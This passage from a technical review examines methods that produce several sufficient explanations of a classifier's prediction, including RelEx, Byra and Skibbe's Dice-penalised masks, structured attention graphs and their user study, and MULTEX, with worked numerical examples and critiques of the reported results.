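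Tai and colleagues therefore treat disagreement between masks as a sign of noise. Their correction multiplies each edge's value by 1 − η × (the change between the two masks), with a minimum of 0. With η set to 1, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4. RelEx's diversity term would reward the same change. The result suggests that a difference between two masks is weak evidence of a second reason for the prediction. It doesn't prove that RelEx's masks differ mainly in noise, because Tai and colleagues produce their masks by a different procedure.

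Zhang and colleagues wrote that their method "learns diverse masks, where at least one of them corresponds to the right reason". Their evidence for this is these two molecules. The paper does not measure how much the masks differed or how often one of several masks matched the known structure. The study involved no users, and the paper supports its remark that diverse explanations can increase trust with a citation.

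Zhang and colleagues also chose loosely between masks in these examples. They preferred the larger mask for one molecule and the smaller for the other, both times because it looked more sensible given what chemists know. That makes the chosen mask more plausible, but whether it is more faithful depends on the black box.

### When the right reason is a known structure

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez treated being right for the right reasons as a property of a model's rules. In RelEx, the "right reason" is a structure that people already know is connected with the label, such as the grid around a grid node or the ring around a carbon atom. An explanation scores well if it matches that structure. Evaluation is easy because nobody has to interview an expert, but it assumes that the model uses the structure too.

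Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) state the assumption openly in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*. They write that a good explainer should highlight the correct nodes if the model is right for the right reasons. But if the model has learned something else, an explainer that highlights those nodes is wrong about the model and still scores highly. Because the black box's errors are hard to separate from the explainer's, Zhang and colleagues also reported a second measure, which compares an explanation with how the model's output changes when parts of the graph are removed. On this measure, the best version of RelEx practically tied with GNNExplainer on MUTAG.

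Scoring explainers against a single known structure also misjudges them when part of that structure is enough for the model to predict correctly. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* made this point about graph benchmarks in general. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the argument, if a model can give the correct output after detecting only part of a planted structure, nobody should expect an explainer to find all of it.

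Suppose the planted grid is three nodes by three, so it has 12 edges, and a model labels a node "grid" whenever it finds one closed square of four edges around it. (A tree contains no closed loops, so this rule would work if there were no noisy edges.) An explainer that gives 1 to the four edges of one square and 0 to every other edge has found a minimal sufficient explanation. Its AUC is only 0.67, because the other eight edges of the grid tie with all the edges outside the grid. To score 1, the explainer would have to mark the whole grid, most of which the model doesn't need for this prediction. The benchmark therefore rewards complete structures, while the sparsity penalty in RelEx favors small ones.

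Fontanesi and colleagues measured how misleading a single accepted answer can be. They trained three types of graph network on four synthetic datasets, and all the networks reached perfect accuracy. In three of the datasets, a model could also separate the classes perfectly by the average number of edges per node. In one of these, the average was exactly 2 for graphs with a planted ring and 2.08 for graphs with a planted "house", a square with a triangle on top.

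One network, a graph echo state network, appeared to have learned this shortcut. The researchers explained its predictions with CAM, which scores each node by its contribution to the output. These explanations had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.81 when compared with the planted structures, but 1.0 on all three datasets when compared with the nodes that had more than three edges. For another network, the same change lowered the scores on all three datasets. CAM's first scores for the echo state network were therefore mediocre because the network was not relying on the planted structures.

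Their other explainer, integrated gradients, gave less clear results. It matched the highly connected nodes well even for some networks that seemed to rely on the planted structures, and Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that it favours such nodes whatever the network relies on. The CAM results are better evidence, but they concern different models that use different reasons. That is a separate problem from one model having several reasons, though both lead to the same mistake in scoring.

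Sometimes a model doesn't use the planted structure. *DT+GNN* (2022) builds a graph network from decision trees so that people can read its rules. On a dataset where each graph contains either a house or a ring, the network learned to recognise only houses and classified every other graph as a ring. Such a model uses no positive evidence for "ring", so an explainer that highlighted the ring would be describing the dataset rather than the model. The tree nodes in TREE-GRID could have the same problem if the network predicts "tree" whenever it finds no grid.

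One remedy is to list every valid structure and score an explanation against the closest match. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) does this with the Jaccard overlap. Its example is MUTAG, where a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group is a valid reason to call a molecule mutagenic. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use the same rule for molecules with two benzene rings, accepting either ring or both.

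If the pentagon, the hexagon and the pair were all valid answers for RelEx's first molecule, its two masks would both get the top score, even though one is larger. But this scoring is reliable only if the list of valid answers is complete and the model uses one of them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a trained network may have learned only one of the possible reasons, or one that isn't on the list.

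The closest-match rule still gives no credit for variety, so an explainer that returns the same ring five times scores as well as one that finds both rings. Other benchmark designs avoid this issue by removing redundant explanations. Agarwal and colleagues also built a generator of synthetic graphs whose accepted explanations are unique, and *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) notes that graph benchmarks usually contain only one cause of each label. This makes the scores for single masks fairer, but a method like RelEx then has no second reason to find.

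The same 2023 paper offers a way to test faithfulness without assuming that the model is right. Its MixMotif dataset links each planted structure to one type of background graph, with adjustable strength. At zero there is no link. At higher settings, a network can learn to rely on the background, and a good explainer should then reveal this bias instead of marking the planted structure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares eight graph explainers on ten tasks without relying on known structures, but none of the eight searches for a second mask.

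The two-ring molecules would allow a direct test of RelEx's diversity term. Researchers could train a model to detect benzene, confirm that it still does so when either ring is removed, and use RelEx to generate two masks. If the term works as intended, each mask should contain a different ring, and the model should still detect benzene when given either ring alone.

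## Successive masks over an image: Byra and Skibbe, 2025

RelEx's diversity term could reward a mask for adding parts that had no effect on the prediction. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) also learn one mask after another, but on photographs, and they penalise overlap instead of rewarding difference. They control the size of each mask separately.

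### Extremal perturbations

Their method builds on the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, who call the smallest one that reaches the score threshold an extremal perturbation.

Fong and colleagues fix the mask's area by sorting its values and comparing the sorted list with that of a perfect mask. Gradient descent can't use a count of pixels for this, because a count changes in jumps. For four pixels and an area of 50%, the perfect list is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the values (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) sorts to (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), and the penalty, which is the average squared difference between the lists, is 0.055. The penalty is the same wherever the large values lie in the image, so it fixes the mask's size while the class score determines its position.

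Going from small areas to large ones makes sense only if larger masks score higher. Fong and colleagues found that larger masks did score higher, up to the chosen area, for 98.45% of the photographs they tested from ImageNet, a large standard collection.

### A network in place of the pixel mask

Fong and colleagues search for the mask at each area from scratch, so in a photograph with two sufficient regions, the 5% mask might cover the hull of a boat and the 10% mask its sail. Byra and Skibbe wanted masks that grow steadily with the area. They replaced the grid of mask values with an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes a pixel's position and the desired area and returns the mask value there. Running the network at every position produces the whole mask.

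In each of 4,000 training steps, the procedure picks a random area between 2.5% and 20% and computes the mask for it. It smooths the mask, fills the removed part with a blurred copy of the photograph, and runs the classifier on the result. It then adjusts the small network to minimise

area penalty − class probability of the masked image

After training, Byra and Skibbe try mask areas of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% and keep the smallest that reaches the threshold. One network produces the masks for all four areas, and they change gradually from one area to the next. This looks tidier, but it can hide from the user that hull and sail were nearly tied, which a jump from one to the other would have shown.

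Byra and Skibbe concede that they explain one black box by training another, which might make the method less trustworthy. That worry was more serious for RelEx, which searches for masks using a stand-in for the model, whereas Byra and Skibbe have the classifier itself score every candidate mask.

### The loop and the Dice penalty

To get several explanations of one prediction, Byra and Skibbe proceed as follows:

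1. Learn a first mask with the objective above.
2. Add up all the masks found so far, pixel by pixel, and cap each value at 1.
3. Train a new network from scratch, with an extra penalty for overlap between its mask and the capped sum.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list has the length chosen in advance.

Because of the cap, a pixel that two masks keep fully counts only once. Small values still add up, so a pixel with a value of 0.1 in each of four masks counts as 0.4.

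The overlap penalty is a soft version of the Dice coefficient, which works for fractional masks:

Dice = 2 × Σ (new × old) / (Σ new + Σ old)

Byra and Skibbe cite *V-Net* (Milletari, Navab and Ahmadi, 2016), a paper on medical scans, instead of writing out their formula. The formula in *V-Net* squares each value in the denominator. The table applies the formula with and without this squaring to the four-part masks from the RelEx example, where the earlier mask is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1).

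| New mask | What it keeps | Dice, plain | Dice, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | The same two parts | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Almost nothing | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | All four parts | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) | The other two parts | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Both versions penalise a repeated mask heavily and give almost the same penalty to the opposite mask and the nearly empty one. Like the Jaccard overlap, and unlike RelEx's cross-entropy, they reward adding parts to a mask only while the masks still overlap. Here the area penalty limits even that reward, because the added parts make the mask too large.

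With a soft penalty, the search can also find explanations that share a feature. Suppose a model needs any two of three features, and the first mask keeps A and B. A mask that keeps B and C has a Dice coefficient of 0.5 with the first, so with a class probability of 0.9 its total is −0.4. Keeping only C avoids the overlap, but if the probability then falls to 0.05, the total is no better than −0.05. The search therefore favors B and C, a pair that Carter and colleagues' procedure would miss.

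The balance between the terms is less reassuring. Byra and Skibbe give both penalties a weight of 1, and the class probability can't exceed 1. An exact copy of an on/off mask has a Dice coefficient of 1, so even with a probability of 0.95 its total is 0.05. A patch of the right size with a probability of zero and no overlap has a lower total, 0, so the search for a second mask would favor this useless patch over a repeat of a very good explanation.

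The penalty also weakens as the list grows, because the sum of the earlier masks enlarges the denominator. After four separate masks of equal size, the penalty for repeating one of them is only 0.4. A copy with a probability of 0.95 then has a total of −0.55, which beats any new region with a probability below 0.55. The fifth mask may therefore repeat old evidence, something the second mask could not do.

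The objective also penalizes an empty mask, even when no relevant region is left to find. If the target area is 10%, an empty mask incurs an area penalty of 0.10, while an irrelevant patch covering 10% of the image incurs none. Unlike Carter and colleagues' procedure, the loop has no rule for stopping early.

### Precision over three masks

Byra and Skibbe tested their method on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 photographs in 50 categories, with detailed outlines of the objects. The classifier was ResNet50, a widely used image network. They measured precision, the share of a mask that lies inside the outline, and the hit rate, the share of masks with a precision above 0.5.

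| Mask | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 72% |
| Second | 0.42 | 42% |
| Third | 0.30 | 24% |
| Best of the three | 0.73 | 77% |

When Byra and Skibbe compared single masks, their method had a precision of 0.68, against 0.63 for ordinary extremal perturbations. On PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 categories, their method scored 0.44 and extremal perturbations scored 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant.

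The later masks fall increasingly outside the object, and the third may do little better than chance. Suppose an object fills 35% of the photograph and each mask covers a separate 10%. At the measured precisions, the first two masks together cover a part of the object equal to 11% of the photograph. The rest of the object, 24% of the photograph, lies in the 80% not yet masked, so a third mask placed at random there would have an expected precision of 0.30, the same as the measured value. Whether this happened depends on the sizes of the objects and masks, which Byra and Skibbe do not report.

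The best-of-three score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Picking the best mask by comparing each one with the outline can never lower the score, and a user with a new photograph has no outline. Three random restarts without the penalty might have produced an equally good best mask. Without that comparison, we cannot attribute the rise from 0.68 to 0.73 to the Dice penalty.

### Water and sky

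For one photograph from PASCAL VOC, Byra and Skibbe show five successive explanations of the prediction "boat". Some cover parts of the boat, while others cover water and sky. The fifth covers water and sky together, and Byra and Skibbe suggest that the network may compare the two. The network was a different ResNet50, trained for PASCAL VOC, so the precision figures above do not apply to it.

Byra and Skibbe conclude that the network associates boats with their usual surroundings as well as their parts. That is plausible for water, which few other categories would share. Sky is weaker evidence for a boat, since it is at least as typical of the planes in the same collection.

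The loop could have produced these masks even if the network ignored the boat's surroundings, because it has to mark something and the penalty pushes it away from the boat. Five non-overlapping masks of the largest size allowed, 20% of the photograph, would cover all of it, so the last mask would have to cover whatever area the other four left out.

The class score of each later mask alone would help to separate these readings, but the published results report only precision. Each score could be compared with that of the fully blurred photograph. If the blurred photograph scored 0.10 and the water mask raised the score to 0.90, the water would matter to the prediction. If the scores were 0.30 and 0.35, the mask would mostly be a product of the penalty. Random patches of the same size would provide a second baseline.

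Even a high score would not prove that the water alone is enough, because the network might still recognise the blurred boat from its rough shape and colour once sharp water surrounds it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness of blurring by mixing the blurred photograph with a distorted version of itself, for example flipped, swirled and recoloured. Repeating the water test with such a fill, or with the boat replaced by part of an unrelated photograph, would show whether the water is enough without the boat.

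If the water passed that test, the mask would be faithful despite its low precision, and would reveal a bad reason for the prediction.

### Different masks without a penalty

Searches can find different masks without a diversity penalty. Byra and Skibbe show photographs for which networks with different random starting weights produced plausible masks that did not overlap. These masks are more likely to reflect separate reasons for the prediction than masks learned under the penalty, because nothing steered each search away from the best region it could find. They trained five networks per photograph to see how much the results varied, but they report average scores and not how often the masks covered different regions.

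Other mask methods seem to depend less on the starting point. Trędowicz and colleagues report stable masks across random starts. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes the mask as a smooth closed outline, and nine starting positions in one photograph all led to the same object. Its objective probably contributes to this, because it rewards a region both for preserving the network's internal description of the image and for destroying that description when removed. If the outline enclosed only the hull, the sail would still preserve part of the description, so the objective favors enclosing both. A stable mask therefore doesn't prove that the prediction has only one sufficient reason.

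The method of Karimzadeh and colleagues can also learn two or four outlines at once, but it tests them together as a single explanation, so no outline has to be sufficient alone. Byra and Skibbe's masks are supposed to be alternatives, and each is tested separately.

Training one of Byra and Skibbe's networks takes about three minutes on a powerful graphics card, so making three masks for each of the 752 test photographs would take roughly 113 hours. Random restarts would need the same computation but could run in parallel, whereas each penalised mask can be trained only after the previous one. A sensible procedure would be to try restarts first and use the penalty only if the restarts keep returning the same region.

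### Blocking earlier regions completely

Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, forbid overlap rather than penalise it. Their method produces counterfactual explanations by using a pretrained image generator to edit a photograph until the classifier changes its prediction, for example from "blond" to "not blond". It then adds up the differences between the original and all the edited versions so far. Where the total is large, it is meant to block further changes by repeatedly restoring the original content while generating the next version.

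(The printed formula seems to have its inequality the wrong way round. It selects the areas that earlier edits left alone, and restoring those would force the next edit into the same place as before.)

Blocking needs a threshold for what counts as a change, but no weight to balance overlap against the class score. It also makes failure visible, because the method has no further counterfactual to show if no edit outside the blocked areas changes the prediction. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the method in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* and note that a photograph usually allows only one or two distinct counterfactuals.

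Bender and colleagues also tested what their lock on earlier changes contributes. They used synthetic pictures of a square on a plain background, with a classifier that wrongly relied on the background. When they replaced the lock with random variation, the diversity score fell from 95.5 to 7.4. A score of 0 means that two counterfactuals change the same features in the same way.

They then measured how useful the counterfactuals were for repairing the classifier. A simulated user, who knew the correct answers, used the counterfactuals to improve the training data. With the lock, retraining removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors, compared with 89.9% without it. So a very large gain in variety brought only a small gain in usefulness, perhaps because the classifier had one main flaw that a single good counterfactual could expose.

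Blocking regions doesn't guarantee variety either. Zeid and Bender tested a classifier of hair colour on portraits where blond hair was strongly linked to gender. Their method scored 35.8 for diversity, the lowest of the five methods compared. They attribute low scores in such cases to classifiers that rely on a few dominant features. Two edits can also change separate parts of a face but have the same effect, such as making the person look more masculine.

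These results don't transfer directly to masks, because a prediction can have different numbers of counterfactuals and sufficient masks. If either the hull or the sail is enough for the model to predict "boat", there are two sufficient masks, but a counterfactual has to remove both parts. If the model needs both, there is only one sufficient mask, but removing either part gives a counterfactual. When a model has several sufficient regions, blocking everything that the first counterfactual changed may leave no second counterfactual to find.

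### Scoring masks when several are valid

The usual deletion test rates a hull mask poorly if the sail keeps the prediction alive. Singh and colleagues designed a metric in May 2026 to treat such masks more fairly. Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI, depends on a cutoff that divides the image into marked pixels and the rest:

MSI = ½ × [(accuracy with only the marked pixels − accuracy with only the rest) + (accuracy while revealing the marked pixels − accuracy while hiding them)] − share of the image marked

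The rest of the image stays removed during the revealing and hiding, so the sail can't support the prediction while the hull disappears. The last term penalises large masks.

Suppose the hull and the sail each fill 10% of the photograph, either one is enough for the model to predict "boat", and the water doesn't affect the prediction. If we count accuracy as 1 or 0 and give all marked pixels equal values, the scores are as follows.

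| Marked region | Only marked − only rest | Revealing − hiding | Share marked | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Hull and sail | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| An equal area of water | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.10 | −0.6 |

The metric clearly separates the hull from the irrelevant water, so it would help to identify the useless masks among Byra and Skibbe's later ones. But the hull alone scores only half as much as the hull and sail together, because the metric compares the hull with the rest of the image, and the sail there lowers the hull's score. A method that returns each sufficient region as its own small mask will therefore score lower than one that merges them.

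Singh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that a score near 0 can mean either that a mask is too large or that it is small and sufficient but other valid masks exist. A user who sees only the score can't tell which is the case.

On the CIFAR-10 images, where Singh and colleagues suspect that several masks are often valid, their explainer scored 0.007 and Grad-CAM, a popular rival, scored −0.225. The size penalty accounts for the whole lead. Before that penalty, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, 0.374 to 0.345, but it marked 60% of the image on average, compared with 34% for Singh and colleagues' explainer.

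## Searching for several sufficient regions and testing them on users: structured attention graphs, 2021

The diversity terms in RelEx and in Byra and Skibbe's loop act during the search for a mask, so either method can produce a mask that is new but useless. An alternative is to collect sufficient regions first and compare them afterwards. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021) did this for photographs in *One Explanation is Not Enough* and, unlike the other two groups, tested the result on users.

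The idea came from an odd result with I-GOS, an earlier method from the same team at Oregon State University that learns one mask per photograph. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of its own research, the team recalls that in some photographs, including one of a school bus, a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, but removing that patch didn't make the network less confident. The team took this as a hint that the network had several ways to reach the same answer.

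### Sufficient regions on a coarse grid

Shitole and colleagues divide each photograph into a grid of seven by seven patches, and a region is any set of these 49 patches. The search keeps or removes whole patches, so it needs no fractional mask values and no weight λ. A minimal sufficient explanation is a region that meets two conditions:

- With only this region visible, the network's confidence in the original class is at least 90% of its confidence for the whole photograph.
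- No smaller region inside it reaches that level.

In the boat example, the network scores the whole photograph at 0.95, so the threshold is 0.855. The hull alone passes with 0.90, and so does the sail. The hull and sail together score 0.95, but they are not minimal because they contain the hull. The second condition would also rule out a pair like RelEx's pentagon and pentagon-plus-hexagon, where one explanation contains the other.

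Later researchers criticised the choice of 90%. At 95%, the threshold for the boat would be 0.9025, so neither part would pass alone and the two explanations would become one.

A grid this coarse gives the search much less freedom than a pixel mask to draw a misleading shape, like the one that made a network classify a picture of a bird as a frog. Shitole and colleagues also round off the corners of the visible patches, because a network might treat a sharp corner as a feature. In their main experiments, they filled the removed area with zeros. When they used a blurred copy instead, regions of a given size were sufficient for more photographs, and they suspect that the zeros had created false edges.

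Large patches lose fine detail. The Oregon team applied iGOS++, a successor to I-GOS with much finer masks, to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. For some patients, a printed character in the corner of the image was enough for the network to make the diagnosis, even with the chest blurred. Grad-CAM, which has low resolution, had highlighted only the chest area. A patch that covers a forty-ninth of the image would show such a character together with whatever surrounds it.

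### Beam search

Even 49 patches allow about 560 trillion different regions, too many to test them all. Shitole and colleagues use beam search, which builds up a limited number of promising regions at the same time. This number, w, is the beam width.

1. Compute an ordinary heatmap of the photograph and average it over each patch, so that every patch has a weight.
2. Start with the w patches that have the highest weights, each as a region of its own.
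3. Extend every region in turn by each of the 15 highest-weighted patches that it doesn't yet contain.
4. Run the classifier on all the extended regions and keep the w regions with the highest confidence.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the regions reach the 90% threshold.

With a width of 15, each round tests up to 225 regions. Finding the explanations for one photograph took 28 seconds on average, compared with 5 seconds for an I-GOS heatmap and roughly three minutes for each of Byra and Skibbe's masks (on different hardware).

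The heatmap in the first step limits what the search can find. A region of ten patches can only contain patches from the heatmap's top 24, because the search adds the tenth patch to a region of nine and considers only the 15 highest-ranked patches outside that region. If the heatmap highlights only the hull, the patches of the sail may rank too low for the search to try them. Keeping only the most confident regions can also fill the beam with slight variations of one region. A wider beam helps, and it found more explanations per image.

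As a check, Shitole and colleagues also tested every combination of the ten highest-weighted patches. This search ignored all other patches, and it found fewer explanations than the beam search. Researchers are still working on better searches. *DD-CAM* (2026), for example, looks for minimal explanations with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink a failing test case to its essential part.

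### Choosing three

This kind of search can return many regions that differ by a patch or two, far more than a user would want to see. Shitole and colleagues therefore pick three, aiming to minimize the largest overlap between any two. They approximate this greedily, at each step adding the candidate whose largest overlap with the regions already chosen is smallest.

Suppose the search has found four regions of three patches each, with the patches numbered:

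| Region | Patches | Shared with A | Shared with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | – | 0 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | – |

If the selection starts with A, it adds D, which shares no patches with A. It then picks C over B, because C shares one patch with A and B shares two. Greedy selection can miss the best set of three. If A shared one patch with each of three other regions, and those three shared no patches with one another, starting with A would give an overlap of 1 when 0 was possible.

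Unlike Byra and Skibbe's penalty, this selection can't sacrifice sufficiency for difference, because every candidate has already passed the 90% test. If all the candidates are variations of one region, the user sees three variations of that region, which fairly represent what the search found, although the search may have missed other sufficient regions.

### From regions to a graph

From three regions, a user learns what is enough for the prediction, but not what happens when part of a region is missing. Shitole and colleagues add this information by deleting patches one at a time. Each chosen region becomes a starting node. Below it are copies of the region with one patch removed, and below those are copies with another patch removed. Every node shows the network's confidence. The result is a structured attention graph rather than a set of separate trees, because two different regions can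 shrink to the same smaller one.

Suppose the hull of the boat covers three patches and the sail two. Part of the graph might then contain these nodes:

| Visible patches | Confidence in "boat" |
|---|---|
| Bow, middle, stern | 0.90 |
| Middle, stern | 0.40 |
| Bow, stern | 0.70 |
| Bow, middle | 0.80 |
| Upper sail, lower sail | 0.90 |
| Lower sail | 0.60 |
| Upper sail | 0.35 |

Of the hull's parts, the bow matters most, since confidence falls by 0.50 without it. This holds only while the sail is hidden, because the network would recognise the boat without the bow if the sail were visible.

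The graph can also help explain mistakes. VGGNet, the image network that Shitole and colleagues studied, labelled a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart". The graph linked this label to a fence on the coast that looks like a cart, and to the fence's reflection. With both visible, the network's confidence was above 83%. With only the fence it was 52%, and the reflection wasn't enough by itself. This finding is useful to a developer, but it concerns the parts of one explanation and doesn't depend on having a second one.

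### How many explanations a photograph has

Shitole and colleagues ran their searches on ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. About 80% had at least one minimal sufficient explanation of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image. When the researchers took the regions from Grad-CAM or I-GOS heatmaps instead, ten patches were enough for only about 50% of the photographs. These results come from VGGNet, a 2014 network, but they show that a heatmap can easily miss a small sufficient region.

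The paper's figures for the number of explanations per photograph contradict each other. For the widest beam, when no two explanations may share a patch, one table gives a mean of 1.87 and a most common number of 2. A second table, for the same search and rule, gives one explanation for 79% of photographs, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%.

If 79% had one, the most common number was 1. The percentages also imply a mean of only about 1.2. To raise the mean to 1.87, the remaining 3% of photographs would need more than 20 explanations each. The variance would then be about 14, but the first table gives 1.01. The figures are also inconsistent when two explanations may share one patch. The mean is 4.51 and the most common number is 3, yet 59% of photographs had only one.

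The appendix repeats the 1.87 beside a figure of 1.73 for another network, ResNet, and discusses only the difference between the two networks. It doesn't explain the contradiction. The 1.87 can't be an average over just the photographs with several explanations either, because that average would be at least 2.

The percentages are probably the more reliable figures. In its 2021 review, the team wrote that about 30% of photographs had more than one explanation if one shared patch was allowed. This fits the second table, which lists 31% with between two and five. The review also gives the sample as 5,000 photographs instead of 50,000. On these numbers, roughly one photograph in five had a second explanation that shared nothing with the first. The paper's summary figure of about two explanations per image is too high.

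Any such count also depends on the network, the fill value and the rule for overlap. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used beam search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs to compare 13 networks. The table shows four of them. ResNet50 is an older convolutional network, and Swin-T is a transformer. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and LeViT-256 is a transformer trained with a convolutional network as its teacher. The last column counts the smaller regions within the explanations that still gave at least half of the original confidence.

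| Network | Explanations, blurred fill | Patches per explanation, blurred fill | Explanations, grey fill | Partial regions, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 6.62 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 9.38 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 10.03 | 7,268 |
| LeViT-256 | 12.59 | 5.50 | 11.01 | 254 |

These counts are much higher than Shitole and colleagues', mostly because they include explanations that overlap heavily. Twelve regions of five or six patches can't fit into a grid of 49 without overlapping. The order of the networks also depends on the fill. ConvNeXt-T has more explanations than Swin-T with a blurred fill, but fewer with a grey one.

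The last column may matter more to users. LeViT-256 has many small explanations, and each fails quickly when patches are missing. Jiang and colleagues call this disjunctive, because the network works roughly like an "or" over separate regions. Swin-T's confidence declines gradually as patches disappear, which they call compositional. A list of sufficient regions is less informative for a network like Swin-T, because a region just below the threshold works almost as well as one just above it. The graph would show the gradual decline, but it would contain thousands of partial regions, too many for anyone to read.

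Jiang and colleagues traced much of this difference to the way a network rescales its internal values. Switching two of the newer networks to batch normalisation, the method common in older convolutional networks, removed about 80% of their partial regions but hardly changed their accuracy. So a developer can alter how many separate reasons a network has for its predictions without intending to.

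### Sixty students and ten questions

For the user study, Shitole and colleagues recruited sixty engineering students and divided them into three groups. One group saw structured attention graphs, one saw I-GOS heatmaps and one saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. All the students answered ten questions about VGGNet.

Each question showed a photograph, the network's classification, and two copies of the photograph with different parts blurred. The students picked the copy they thought the network would be more likely to assign to the original class, first without an explanation and then with one. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The task is close to the forward simulation that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, and it measures understanding more directly than asking whether an explanation seems helpful.

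The students got 8.6 answers right on average with the graph, 5.4 with I-GOS, and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. The difference between the graph and either heatmap was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). According to the team's review, accuracy without any explanation was 57%, so the heatmaps made the students slightly worse, though not significantly.

The team suspects that heatmaps misled the students by drawing their attention to a single explanation. In the boat example, suppose one copy hides the whole hull and the other hides the sail and the bow. A student whose heatmap marks only the hull will probably choose the second copy, where two thirds of the hull is visible. But the network gives the first copy 0.90, because the sail is visible, and the second only 0.40.

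The gain with the graph was large but uneven. If every student had had the same 86% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of their scores would have been at most 1.1. It was 1.7, so some students evidently got much more out of the graph than others.

The students also spent about 70% more time on average with the graph than with a heatmap. They spent no more time with a heatmap than with no explanation.

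According to the review, the task was to predict the network's behaviour on images with multiple explanations, where a single heatmap is most likely to mislead. Most ImageNet photographs had only one explanation, according to the more reliable of the two tables, so a study with randomly chosen photographs would probably find a smaller advantage.

The questions also resembled the display: students had to compare two partly hidden photographs, and the graph consists of such photographs with the network's confidence written beside them. A student could often find the nodes most like the two in the question and compare their numbers. The team noticed that users of an earlier version spent much of their time doing this. Such matching is a legitimate use of an explanation, but it is a narrower skill than predicting what the network will do with a new photograph of a boat.

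### Which part of the display helped

The full display combined several regions, the confidence after each deletion, and an interactive feature that highlighted the nodes most similar to the copy in question. To separate their effects, Shitole and colleagues recruited forty more people and split them between two reduced versions. One group saw the graph without the highlighting, and the other saw the starting regions with highlighting but none of the deletions below them. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full display.

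According to the review, the highlighting raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. The review also reports that an earlier version of the graph, without highlighting, did not improve performance, although people spent 140% more time on it than on questions with no explanation. In the published study, the graph without highlighting did beat the heatmaps. The two reports are compatible, because 66% is 12 to 13 points above the heatmap groups' 53% and 54%, but only 9 points above the 57% that students reached with no explanation.

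The version with only the regions comes closest to testing variety by itself, but Shitole and colleagues show its average score only in a plot. They report that people did worse with this version than with the full graph and took less time, but not that they did better than with a heatmap. Only people who had used the graph or one of its reduced versions scored 8 or more, so the regions alone may have helped a few people, which is weak support for the idea that seeing several explanations improves understanding.

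Even if users had done clearly better with the regions than with the heatmaps, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the two displays differ in format and interactivity as well as in the number of explanations. A more informative study would give one group a single region with its deletions and another group three regions with theirs.

The questions could also be divided. Suppose one copy of the boat hides the sail and the bow, and the other hides the sail and the stern. The user can answer this question from the nodes under the hull alone, which show 0.40 for the first copy and 0.80 for the second. The earlier question, with the whole hull hidden in one copy, requires the user to know about the sail. If several explanations help because they are different, the advantage should appear mainly in questions like the earlier one, but the paper reports only one total for all ten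 questions.

### Confidence in an answer and trust in a model

Later researchers have cited this study as evidence on users' confidence, which here means how sure the students were of their own answers. In the heatmap groups, confidence ratings were almost the same for right and wrong answers. The students with the graph were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. This is good evidence that they had some idea of what they knew, although they averaged only 1.4 wrong answers each, so the sample of ratings for wrong answers is small.

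The same pattern appeared with both reduced versions, including the one that showed only the regions. This is the study's best evidence that variety itself helps, since those students had no information about deletions. But they also had highlighting, which the heatmap groups lacked.

Shitole and colleagues measured neither reported trust in the network nor reliance on it. A student can be sure that VGGNet will fail to recognise the boat once the sail and the bow are hidden, and trust the network less for that reason. In the abstract of *One Explanation is Not Enough*, the researchers claim only that users were more accurate. In the paper, they write that better mental models and "appropriate trust" justify the extra time, but they expected the effect on trust and did not test it.

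The team had reason to distinguish trust in a network from the ability to predict its output. In many of its user studies on an earlier explanation method, simple heatmaps had increased people's trust without improving their predictions, and some people's predictions had become worse.

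## Limiting overlap after the search: MULTEX, 2023 to 2025

Shitole and colleagues picked three regions per photograph, regardless of how similar they were. With MULTEX, the user sets how much any two explanations may overlap, and the tool returns as many as it can find within that limit. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024) introduced the method as MultiReX in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*. A 2025 version of the paper compares MULTEX with structured attention graphs on several networks.

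### What counts as an explanation

Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels for which the network gives the same top class as for the whole photograph when every other pixel is set to a fixed value. If the network also gives that class to a completely masked image, the explanation is the empty set.

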